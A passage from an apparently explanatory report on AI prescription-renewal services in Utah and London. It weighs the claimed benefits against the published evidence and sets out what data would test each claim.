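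In the announcement, the MHRA doesn't list any outcomes or specify whether a clinician must confirm each device's output. That requirement may differ between products, since a tool that drafts a report and one that discharges patients need different safeguards. London has a practical advantage over Utah because the NHS gives each patient a single number that appears in both GP and hospital records. The longer timetable should also allow more time to follow patients after treatment.

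### The promised benefits so far

The case for AI renewals depends on benefits as well as safety, and Utah has published very little about either outcome.

| Possible benefit | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster access | Anecdotes about 24-hour service and immediate answers | Time from request to tablets, including escalated cases |
| Lower cost | A $4 fee, but no published comparison | Total cost to patients and insurers, including later care |
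| Better adherence | No published figures | Days covered, compared with similar patients |
| Fewer hospital visits | No published figures | Linked hospital records |
| More time for clinicians | Some pharmacists find the service convenient | Clinician minutes per renewal, including reviews |

The anecdotes come from the Office's three-month update, which also mentions more thorough medical histories. The anecdotes are plausible, and a patient who needs tablets on a Sunday night would probably value the service. But they don't show how many patients would otherwise have gone without medicine.

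The May memorandum compares waits of weeks or months for a new-patient appointment with minutes for an AI renewal. This comparison is fair for patients without a doctor. A patient who has one can usually request a renewal without a new appointment and may pay nothing for it, so the AI could save her little time and cost her $4 more. Doctors also save little time as long as they still have to review every renewal.

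The strongest potential benefit is preventing gaps in treatment. Medical Economics (2026) relays the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic could find out how common this is by asking each patient at the start how many days of tablets they have left and how soon they could get a renewal elsewhere. Patients with two days left and a three-week wait stand to gain a great deal, but if most have a month's supply and a doctor who answers within a day, the state would have much less reason to accept extra risk.
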